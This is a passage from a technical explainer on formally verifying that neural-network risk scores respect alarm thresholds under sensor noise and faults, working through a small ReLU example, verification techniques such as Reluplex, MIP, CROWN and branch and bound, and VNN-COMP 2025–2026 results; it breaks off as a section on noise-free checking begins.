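# Verifying that learned risk scores stay on the right side of a threshold under noise and real sensor variation

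## What it means for a learned risk score to respect a threshold

A learned risk score is a single number that a trained model computes from sensor readings. An engineer fixes a threshold, written τ, and when the score crosses τ, an alarm sounds or a machine acts, for instance by closing a valve. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes an airborne wildfire detector that issues an alert when its confidence score exceeds τ. In other systems the number is called cost or remaining life. Low values of remaining life signal danger, so the alarm sounds when the number falls below τ, but the problem is the same.

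A threshold on a learned risk score is hard to trust because nobody writes the rule that produces the score. If a programmer writes an alarm rule by hand, anyone can read it and work out when the alarm will go off. Training instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, which cover only some of the readings the sensors could deliver. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network cannot learn robustness (small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output) from data alone, because the requirement also covers inputs outside the data. The same is true of staying on one side of a threshold, so someone has to write that requirement down separately.

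The written requirement is a threshold property, meaning that the score must be at most τ (or, in the other direction, at least τ) for every input in a given region. This is a simple case of the general form that Cordeiro and colleagues give for properties of networks, which is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x, where f is the network, P is a condition on the inputs and Q is a condition on the outputs. A single counterexample, an input that meets P but breaks Q, is enough to refute the property.

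A learned risk score respects the threshold τ if it stays at or below τ in normal conditions and at or above τ in dangerous ones. Breaking the first requirement causes a false alarm, and breaking the second causes a missed alarm. Refaeli and colleagues rank a missed fire as the worse failure, and most people would agree, though repeated false alarms will probably make a crew slower to evacuate. A model needs to meet both requirements to be useful, because a score that is always zero meets the first and a score that is always huge meets the second.

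Some safety properties of networks compare scores with each other rather than with a fixed threshold τ. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises pilots on avoiding a collision and computes one score for each of five possible manoeuvres. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) lists a property that sets intervals for the distance, angles and speeds of a far-off intruder and requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score of the five. If all five scores rose by the same amount, the advice would not change, but the same rise in a risk score could move it across τ.

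### The example network

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One of the most common such functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a room with a temperature sensor and a gas sensor. Temperature x1 and gas level x2 both run on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network has two ReLU units:

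- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score = h1 + h2, with τ = 0.42

The unit h1 switches on when temperature and gas add up to more than 0.5. The unit h2 measures how far the temperature exceeds the gas level. The network's weights are round numbers chosen by hand, not learned, so that the arithmetic fits on one line, but it has the same parts as a trained network.

The designer states each threshold property for an operating region, which is a set of true physical conditions. In the normal region, both x1 and x2 lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and the score must be at most 0.42. In the dangerous region, both lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the score must be at least 0.42.

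In the middle of the normal region, at x1 = x2 = 0.3, h1 is 0.1 and h2 is 0, so the score is 0.1. At that region's corner with the most heat and the least gas, x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2, h1 is 0.1 and h2 is 0.2, so the score is 0.3. At the mildest corner of the dangerous region, x1 = x2 = 0.7, h1 is 0.9 and h2 is 0, so the score is 0.9. All three scores are on the required side of the threshold, but proving this for a whole region requires methods that cover infinitely many points at once.

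A threshold property constrains the score only within its own region, and most possible conditions lie in neither region. For example, at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 the score is 1.1 and the alarm sounds. Perhaps it should, since a very hot room with little gas may well be on fire, but neither property requires or forbids the alarm.

Each ReLU unit bends the score along a straight line, x1 + x2 = 0.5 for h1 and x1 = x2 for h2. The two lines divide the square of possible inputs into four pieces. The score is linear on each piece, with the formulas 0, x1 − x2, x1 + x2 − 0.5 and 2·x1 − 0.5. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) divides the inputs of larger networks in the same way, layer by layer.

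The last formula applies where the temperature exceeds the gas level and the two add up to more than 0.5. The gas level cancels out of it and the temperature counts double, so an error in the temperature reading changes the score by twice as much. Where the formula is x1 − x2, more gas *lowers* the score. For example, at x1 = 0.3, raising x2 from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.1. Trained networks can contain such rules even though no safety engineer would write them on purpose. Refaeli and colleagues warn that even a natural expectation, such as a stronger response to a stronger signal, can fail in practice.

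### Why a reading changes

The score depends only on the readings. A reading can change because of random noise, a systematic effect in the sensor, or a change in the room itself.

JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. People usually assume that it averages to zero. Suppose the true values are x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, and an accurate reading gives a score of 0.3. If the temperature sensor reads x1 as 0.42 and then 0.38, the scores are 0.34 and 0.26. Both are below τ, and they average to the correct score of 0.3.

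Averaging scores does not always recover the correct score. At x1 = x2 = 0.3 the correct score is 0.1, but temperature readings of 0.32 and 0.28 give scores of 0.14 and 0.08, which average 0.11, because the unit h2 passes on the upward error and cuts off the downward one. It is safer to average the readings before they reach the network. The network's noise tolerance is how far a single noisy reading can stray before the property fails, and it must be calculated separately.

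Averaging repeated measurements does not remove systematic error, which JCGM defines as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across them. An engineer who knows that a sensor always reads 0.10 too high can subtract 0.10 from each reading, but cannot correct an error that nobody has noticed.

Sensor faults take a few standard forms. Bias adds a constant to the true value. A gain error multiplies the true value by the wrong factor. A stuck sensor repeats one value whatever happens around it. *Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks through the Random Forest Classifier* gives a one-line formula for each of these, and *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to ten, including several kinds of drift. The JCGM's measurement vocabulary defines *instrumental drift* as a change in the indication over time caused by a change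 in the instrument, not in the quantity it measures.

On the example network, with a fault in the temperature sensor only, these errors work out as follows.

| Temperature sensor | Reading | True x1, x2 | Readings received | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | x1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.40, 0.3 | 0.30 | No alarm, correct |
| Bias of +0.10 | x1 + 0.10 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50, 0.3 | 0.50 | False alarm |
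| Gain of 1.25 | 1.25 · x1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.50, 0.3 | 0.50 | False alarm |
| Drift of 0.01 a month, after 7 months | x1 + 0.07 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.47, 0.3 | 0.44 | False alarm |
| Stuck at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.20, 0.7 | 0.40 | Missed alarm |

The biased sensor gives a false alarm at a true temperature of 0.4 whatever the gas level in the normal region, since the gas level cancels out. The stuck sensor is worse because it does no visible harm while the room is normal. At x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, it brings the score down to 0, and the alarm correctly stays silent. The fault matters only when temperature and gas both reach 0.7, where the correct score is 0.9 but the network computes 0.4.

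A simple range check wouldn't catch it either, because a temperature of 0.2 is ordinary. Brandt and colleagues point out that faulty readings can stay within valid physical limits and still mislead. In their opening example, an offset on just one of six sensors badly disrupts a model that estimates heart rate.

Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors. The threshold τ would have to be at least 0.5 to prevent the biased sensor's false alarm and at most 0.4 to detect the danger despite the stuck sensor. At τ = 0.6, the false alarm disappears, but the stuck sensor keeps the score at or below τ for every gas level up to 0.9, the top of the dangerous region.

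Both kinds of failure are familiar in industry. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* sorts sensor errors into delays, offsets and stuck values, which can cause problems such as wrong alarms and safety system malfunctions. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* lists similar faults for a very different instrument: bias, drift, wrong gain, a fixed value and a random loss of accuracy.

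Differences between units are harder to classify as bias or random scatter. One detector may always read 0.02 high and the next one off the production line 0.03 low. The error is a constant bias for the owner of either detector, but it looks like random scatter to the manufacturer, who ships thousands. Refaeli and colleagues report differences of this kind in optical blur between infrared sensors of the same model.

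The remaining case is a real change in what the sensors measure. Suppose temperature and gas both rise from 0.3 to 0.8. Accurate sensors register the rise, the score goes from 0.1 to 1.1, and the alarm sounds. The measurements are correct, and a score that didn't move would be useless. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, base their tests on this distinction between real change and sensor faults. They corrupt the readings that go into a forecasting model but keep the true outcome fixed, so any extra error must come from the fault. They also include faults that distort the timing of readings or cause them to go missing.

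A benchmark's designers know the true conditions and can hold them fixed, but an alarm system receives only sensor readings. If the temperature input is 0.5 and the gas input is 0.3, the true temperature may be 0.5, or it may be 0.4 and the sensor biased. That one pair of readings can't distinguish the two cases, and the score is 0.5 in both because the same inputs always give the same output. The alarm is a mistake if the room is really at 0.4, which is in the normal region, but the designer has not ruled out an alarm at 0.5, which is outside both operating regions.

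### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have fixed some terms for this kind of work. Part 24029-2 of their *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods, which prove a requirement mathematically instead of sampling it with tests. One of these terms is "piecewise linear neural network", which means a network whose units use functions such as ReLU.

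Two of the definitions are close to the matter of thresholds. Stability is the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. They sound like one scale read from opposite ends. The draft that ISO/IEC (2022) circulated for comment has short notes that show why both words are needed: stability means not responding when the input change is noise, and sensitivity means responding when the change is informative. (In the published edition the note on sensitivity has come out the wrong way round, with the more sensitive network *less* likely to respond to informative changes. The draft's version makes more sense.)

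A good alarm should stay off while the room is normal, however much the readings fluctuate, but its score must respond when the room becomes dangerous. In the normal region of the example, the score can vary from 0 to at least 0.3, as long as the decision stays the same. This matches how ISO/IEC treat a classifier, which is tested on whether a particular decision holds for every input in the domain.

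They also distinguish a closed question, "is the variation under this threshold?", from an open one, "what is the largest stable domain?" Checking a threshold property for a given region is a closed question, while finding the noise tolerance is an open one. Robustness properties can also be local, covering the surroundings of one sample from the test data, or global, covering all possible inputs. The example network's properties fall in between, since each covers a range of physical conditions but not every possible input.

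In the standard, relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. Reachability is whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in its environment. Reachability matters when the alarm changes the room in a way the sensors then measure.

ISO/IEC define a domain as a set of possible inputs to the network, characterized by attributes of the environment. The inputs match the true conditions if the sensors are perfect, but real sensors can report something different. When the stuck sensor hides the danger, the true conditions are 0.7 and 0.7, inside the dangerous region, but the network receives 0.2 and 0.7, outside it. A property that covers only readings between 0.7 and 0.9 can therefore be proved true even though the alarm fails to sound.

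### What must be guaranteed, and over which readings?

In a draft of another part of the standard, on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025) ask whether a system's output should stay the same when something disturbs its input, or may change within a limit. For a risk score, the threshold largely determines the answer, since the score may change as long as it does not cross τ. One still has to decide which disturbances count and whether the guarantee must hold for all of them.

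There are five competing views of what it means for a learned risk score to respect a threshold. The first is that it requires a proof for every input in a stated region, because a single overlooked input can be the one that matters. The second is that checks should start with perfect readings, since adding noise won't fix a network that fails without it, and only then establish how much error the result survives. The third, contrary to both, is that a worst case may be so rare that it is of little use to an operator, and that the useful guarantee is a bound on the probability of a wrong crossing. The fourth is that the shape of the error matters more than its size, so a check should cover the bias, drift and stuck values that a particular sensor really produces. The fifth is that if a second sensor, a delay or a human operator stands between the score and the harm, the guarantee should be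 about the whole system, and a score on the wrong side of τ may be tolerable.

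## The case for proving the bound for every input in a region

A test runs the network on one input and compares the score with τ. The normal region of the example network contains infinitely many inputs, so tests can't check them all. On the worst-case view, only a proof that covers the whole region is enough.

A violation can hide in such a gap because ReLU units can build a narrow spike. Suppose the example network had three more units, all reading the temperature alone, which add this to the score:

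100·ReLU(x1 − 0.305) − 200·ReLU(x1 − 0.31) + 100·ReLU(x1 − 0.315)

The sum is zero except between x1 = 0.305 and x1 = 0.315, and it peaks at 0.5 when x1 = 0.31. Testing every combination of temperature and gas in the normal region in steps of 0.02 takes 121 tests, and the score doesn't exceed 0.3 in any of them. Yet at x1 = 0.31 and x2 = 0.3 the score is 0.62, and the alarm sounds in a normal room.

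Searches also miss violations in networks that, unlike the example with weights of 100 and 200, were not deliberately given a spike. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly competition between verifiers. Five verifiers each found violations of 47 of the 186 properties for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark. SobolBox, which samples the region evenly and then climbs from the best samples towards extreme outputs, found 42 in the time allowed. SuperSimple, whose search follows the network's gradient, found 38. Both missed violations even though these networks have only five inputs. On another benchmark SobolBox found all 17 violations, so a good search is often enough, but you can't tell from the search alone whether it has missed any.

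A violation that testing misses can be rare and still cause many wrong decisions. A detector that takes one reading a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, and a thousand such detectors make 31.5 billion. If one reading in a billion fell where the score is wrong, those detectors would make about thirty wrong decisions a year, probably in clusters, since successive readings resemble each other. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of 46 studies, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) also argue that it is hard to get comprehensive guarantees from testing for models whose behaviour is learned from data.

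### The search for a violation

A verifier works on the opposite of the property. For the normal region, it looks for values of x1 and x2 that satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4
- 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
- score > 0.42

If no such values exist, the conditions are unsatisfiable and the threshold property holds. A "satisfiable" result means that the property fails. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes tasks defined this way, and VNN-COMP still uses this definition. A verifier can also run out of time or stop without a result, which leaves the property neither proved nor disproved.

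The convention makes reported violations easy to check, because values that satisfy the conditions are a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. So when two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

A counterexample also shows the designer a specific input that violates the bound. If τ were 0.25, a verifier could return x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, where the score is 0.3. The designer would see that the hottest normal room sets off the alarm, and could raise the threshold, retrain the network or reconsider what counts as normal.

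A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be very useful, because any property it proves is true, even if it sometimes fails to reach an answer.

### Splitting into cases

A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum z and produces an output h. If the unit is on, z is at least 0 and h = z; if it is off, z is at most 0 and h = 0. Both states are linear, so fixing the state of every unit turns the whole network into a single linear formula. Checking whether linear conditions contradict each other is easy, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, has done it since the 1940s.

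In the example network, the four cases are the four linear pieces of the score.

| h1 | h2 | Score | A violation requires | But in the normal region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2·x1 − 0.5 | x1 > 0.46 | x1 ≤ 0.4 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | x1 + x2 > 0.92 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.8 |
| Off | On | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 > 0.42 | x1 − x2 ≤ 0.2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 > 0.42 | Never true |

None of the four cases allows a violation, so the property holds for every point of the normal region.

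An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical cases with arithmetic in this way. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built one for ReLU networks, *Reluplex*, and tested it on ACAS Xu. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

Reluplex saves work by delaying case splits. It treats z and h as separate variables and at first ignores the rule that links them. On the example network, the simplex algorithm might return x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.2, h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.2, for a score of 0.5. This score appears to violate the bound, but the values are inconsistent because z1 is 0.1, so h1 must also be 0.1. The solver can repair this by raising x2 to 0.4, which makes z1 equal to 0.3. But now z2 is 0, while h2 is still 0.2. If such repairs keep undoing one another, the solver picks a unit and splits on it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to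 convolutional networks (common in image recognition), notes that many problems need no split for a given unit.

NeuralSAT, a newer verifier from George Mason University, adds clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When the solver finds that certain unit states can't occur together, it records the conflict and skips every case that contains it. In a network with 300 units, ruling out one combination of states for two units removes a quarter of the cases.

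### Interval bounds

The least computationally demanding way to bound a score is to compute a range for each unit. The highest possible value of a weighted sum uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. The lowest possible value uses the opposite ends.

In the normal region, z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and z2 = x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so h1 is at most 0.3 and h2 is at most 0.2. The score is therefore at most 0.5.

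The bound of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.42, so it doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't show a violation either. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic handles the two units separately and adds two maxima that can't occur together. h1 reaches 0.3 only when the gas level is 0.4, while h2 reaches 0.2 only when the gas level is 0.2.

The same method immediately proves the bound for the dangerous region. Both inputs there are at least 0.7, so z1 is at least 0.9. Since h2 is never negative, the score is also at least 0.9, far above the threshold.

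Intervals also show which units need a case split. In the dangerous region, h1 is always on, so it needs no split. In the normal region, z1 and z2 can each be positive or negative, so both units need one.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact method replaces the cases with switches. Suppose that interval arithmetic has shown that z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Mixed-integer programming gives the unit a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and describes the unit by four linear constraints:

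- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Combined with h ≥ z, this forces h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z can't be negative. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z can't be positive. The constraints therefore describe the on and off states exactly.

For the normal region of the example network, the whole problem is to maximise h1 + h2 subject to:

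- 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5, h1 ≤ 0.3·a1, and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − 0.5 + 0.1·(1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ 0.2·a2, and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.2·(1 − a2)
- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

The maximum score is 0.3, reached wherever x1 = 0.4, whatever the gas level. The threshold property requires only that the score stay below 0.42, but the designer also learns that it stays at least 0.12 below that threshold.

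Commercial solvers such as Gurobi, developed over decades, can solve problems of this kind directly. They start by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. With a1 free, h1 is highest where its two upper limits meet, which gives h1 = 0.75·(z1 + 0.1). The bound on the score is then 0.40, which is low enough for the proof. If it were too high, the solver would fix the switches one by one.

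Network size limits mixed-integer programming, since each undecided unit adds a binary variable. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN uses it only for smaller networks.

### Linear bounds

The bound of 0.40 is also available without any solver. On a graph of ReLU between z = l and z = u, the function bends at zero, and the straight line that joins its two ends lies above it everywhere in between. So for every undecided unit:

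h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

For h1, l is −0.1 and u is 0.3, so the slope is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. For h2, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so the slope is 0.5. Substituting the formulas for z1 and z2 gives:

- h1 ≤ 0.75·(x1 + x2 − 0.4) = 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 − 0.3
- h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2 + 0.2) = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1
- score ≤ 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 − 0.2

Both coefficients in the last line are positive, so the right-hand side is largest at x1 = x2 = 0.4, where it equals 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.40. This is below 0.42, which proves the property for the whole region. The linear bound is tighter than the interval bound because its limits on h1 and h2 depend on the gas level. More gas raises the limit on h1 and lowers the limit on h2, and the two effects partly cancel.

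The bound still overestimates the score. At x1 = x2 = 0.4, the real score is 0.3 and the bound is 0.40. The proof remains valid as long as any error is upward and the bound stays below τ.

CROWN uses this method. Müller and colleagues note that CROWN is mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly, which was proposed independently. In a deeper network, the calculation starts at the score and works backwards. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with a line, which leaves a linear formula in the outputs of the layer before. It repeats this layer by layer until only the sensor readings remain. The values of l and u for each unit come from running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

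A unit in a deeper network can also have a negative weight, so that a higher output lowers the score. An upper bound on the score then requires a *lower* bound on that unit's output. The inequality h ≥ α·z holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope differs from problem to problem. α-CROWN, a refinement of the method, adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten the final bound. Because every allowed slope gives a valid bound, the proof holds whenever the tuning stops.

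Several other verifiers, including PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List and CORA from the Technical University of Munich, run a related calculation forwards. They represent the possible values as zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre plus a few independent terms that each vary between −1 and 1. Each input supplies one term, and each undecided unit adds another for the error of its linear approximation. On the example, the usual zonotope calculation bounds the score by 0.1625 ± 0.2375, so its upper limit is again 0.40. The lower limit is −0.075, which is impossible for a sum of ReLU outputs, but this does not matter here.

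### Branch and bound

If a bound is inconclusive, one can divide the problem and bound the parts separately. Smaller parts have narrower ranges, which usually leads to tighter bounds. A verifier that uses branch and bound repeats a few steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the score for the current part of the region.
2. If the bound is at most τ, discard the part, because it can't contain a violation.
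3. Otherwise, look for an actual violation in it, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is none in sight, split the part in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds for the whole region.

In the example, interval bounds prove the result once the normal region is split at a gas level of 0.3, though they fail on the whole region. In the lower half, h1 and h2 are each at most 0.2. In the upper half, h1 is at most 0.3 and h2 is at most 0.1. Both halves give an upper bound of 0.40.

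The choice of split matters, however. Dividing the region at a *temperature* of 0.3 proves the cooler half, with a bound of 0.3, but the bound for the hotter half stays at 0.5. That bound is loose because it treats the gas level as high and low at the same time, and only a split on the gas level reduces this error.

Even for a small network, the proof also takes much less computation when the true maximum is well below the threshold. If one divides the gas range into strips of width δ, the interval bound is at most 0.3 + δ. A threshold of 0.42 allows strips 0.12 wide, while a threshold of 0.301 requires strips no wider than 0.001, or two hundred of them. At τ = 0.3 the property is still true, but this method would keep splitting forever.

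Splitting on the state of a unit cannot go on forever, because the number of states is finite. Suppose τ were 0.38, so the linear bound of 0.40 no longer suffices. If h2 is on, its output is exactly x1 − x2, and the bound on the score becomes 1.75·x1 − 0.25·x2 − 0.3, which is at most 0.35. If h2 is off, only h1 remains, and the score is at most 0.3. One split on h2 therefore proves the property. A split on h1 would not, since the bound with h1 on is still 0.40. Verifiers use rules of thumb to pick the most promising unit to split, and much of the difference in speed between them probably comes from this choice.

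Each split also adds a constraint that can tighten the bound. If h1 is off, x1 + x2 is at most 0.5. Without this constraint, the linear bound for this case, 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1, reaches 0.2. But 0.5 − x1 − x2 is never negative here, so adding any positive multiple β of it to the bound keeps the bound valid. With β = 0.5, the sum is 0.35 − x2, which is at most 0.15. β-CROWN applies this method to thousands of splits at a time on a graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN combines it with the tuned slopes.

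### Why the worst case grows exponentially

Each undecided unit can be on or off, so n undecided units allow up to 2^n combinations. The example has four. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which would allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations if all were undecided. A verifier with good bounds discards huge groups of combinations at once, but good bounds are not guaranteed to exist.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP shows why no simple trick is likely to remove the problem. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it by translating 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. Each formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and its network can reach a certain output only if some assignment satisfies them all. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

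Risk scores that depend on only a few sensors are also easier to verify. A handful of inputs can't switch hundreds of units independently, so many combinations of unit states are geometrically impossible. A single layer of 50 ReLU units cuts a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2^50 (about a million billion) combinations that independent units would allow. Splitting the inputs is also practical with five inputs but not with several hundred, since halving each of 400 inputs once produces 2^400 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the units on larger ones.

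Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University used a tool called Relusplitter to show how undecided units make verification harder. It rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but units that were decided become undecided. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. In 2026 α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 Relusplitter problems in the competition, while PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without branching, solved 43%.

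### Threshold properties in aviation

Property 1 of ACAS Xu is probably the best-known threshold property for a neural network. Its region describes an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft:

- The distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, or about 17 kilometres.
- One's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second.
- The intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.
- The two angles can take any value.

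Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 for all such inputs. The lowest score determines the advice, so a low value is appropriate here. But property 1 does not guarantee that the advice will be "clear of conflict", because another manoeuvre could score lower.

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, and property 1 applies to all of them. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original checks of the ten ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck solved all 186 problems, which include property 1 for every network. The published running times are not labeled by property, but if the list follows the property numbering, the first 45 entries are for property 1. All 45 are proofs, and PyRAT took less than three seconds for each.

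Branching also matters for those 45 entries. SuperSimple, which uses the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, proved none of the 45. The bounds work without branching on the tiny example network, but in a six-layer network the small errors accumulate.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine enough to appear in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) shows users of MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, how to run the check.

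The Collins Aerospace benchmark is closer to an ordinary alarm. Its three convolutional networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a window of sensor measurements taken during flight. They have 400 to 800 inputs each, because every sensor contributes a value for every time step. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe three kinds of property for them:

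- "If-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.
- Robustness properties start from a recorded input and change between 2 and 16 of its values by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity properties shift values in one direction by 5% to 20% from a recorded input.

An if-then property combines two threshold properties, since the estimate must be at least the bottom of a range and at most the top. For a worn component, the upper limit matters more because an overestimate could keep a failing part in service. A robustness property covers only inputs near one recorded input, and enlarging a whole region to account for noise is a separate step.

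The benchmark contains 62 problems. In 2025 six of the seven verifiers solved all of them, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 23. In 2026, with a new selection of problems, seven verifiers solved all 62, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. More than a quarter of the stated properties were therefore false in each year, for networks that an aerospace company put forward as a realistic use case. The company did not design the properties as a safety certificate, and some of the larger perturbations are severe, so these figures don't measure how dangerous the networks are. But they are a good reason to check, since an engineer might have assumed that many of the false properties were true.

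A third benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, contains threshold properties in their simplest form. Each network has two inputs and one output, like the example network, and the question is whether the output stays on one side of a number. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, generated the networks at random, so they don't come from any real sensor system. The largest have 67 million parameters (the weights and constants that training would adjust). Five tools solved all 32 problems in 2026, so even a very large network can be manageable when it has only two inputs.

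### The verifiers in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP gives ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. It then scales the results so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The table shows the seven tools that completed both years, plus Vibecheck. The percentages are the share of problems each tool solved.

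| Verifier | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | ACAS Xu 2025 | ACAS Xu 2026 | Collins 2025 | Collins 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 59.1% | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 100% | 72.6% |
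| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 54.8% | 29.0% |

α,β-CROWN won in both years, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in 2025 and 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did the year before, that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. CORA's lower share on the Collins problems in 2026 has a simple cause: it proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples. SobolBox is the odd one out, because it infers that a property holds from its search and not from a proof.

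Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write the verifier Vibecheck over two months. It finished second in its first year, with 2,278.6 points to PyRAT's 1,813.6. Expertise that took research groups years to build is evidently becoming easier to reproduce, which should make verifiers more accessible to companies that want to check their own risk scores.

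The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000, and the Collins networks have between 60,000 and 262,000. Yet in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most units decided. The Collins robustness properties are probably easier to prove for the same reason, since they change at most 16 of several hundred inputs.

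Much smaller networks can be harder to verify if every input may vary. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It failed to decide 2,994, about 5% overall and 14% for one network. Kaulen then assembled a benchmark of 60 problems weighted towards the difficult ones, and the best tool in the competition solved 38. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

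Newcomb and Ochoa list scaling to large and complex models among the field's persistent gaps, and these results support that for image classifiers. Risk scores are usually easier to verify, because they often depend on a few sensors or a few hundred values from a time window, and the networks that compute them can be small. For networks like those in ACAS Xu and the Collins benchmark, the best verifiers now decide every property in the competition within minutes, so computing time is no longer a strong reason to test the bound instead of proving it.

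## The case for checking the noise-free property first

The proofs for the example network all cover readings between 0.2 and 0.4, the same range as the true temperatures and gas levels in the normal region. They therefore establish a noise-free property, which assumes that every reading equals the true value, although no real sensor meets that assumption.

Some engineers check the noise-free property first. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues checked a network with clean sensor data before adding noise, though they give no reason for the order. There are good reasons for it, most of which follow from the definitions alone.

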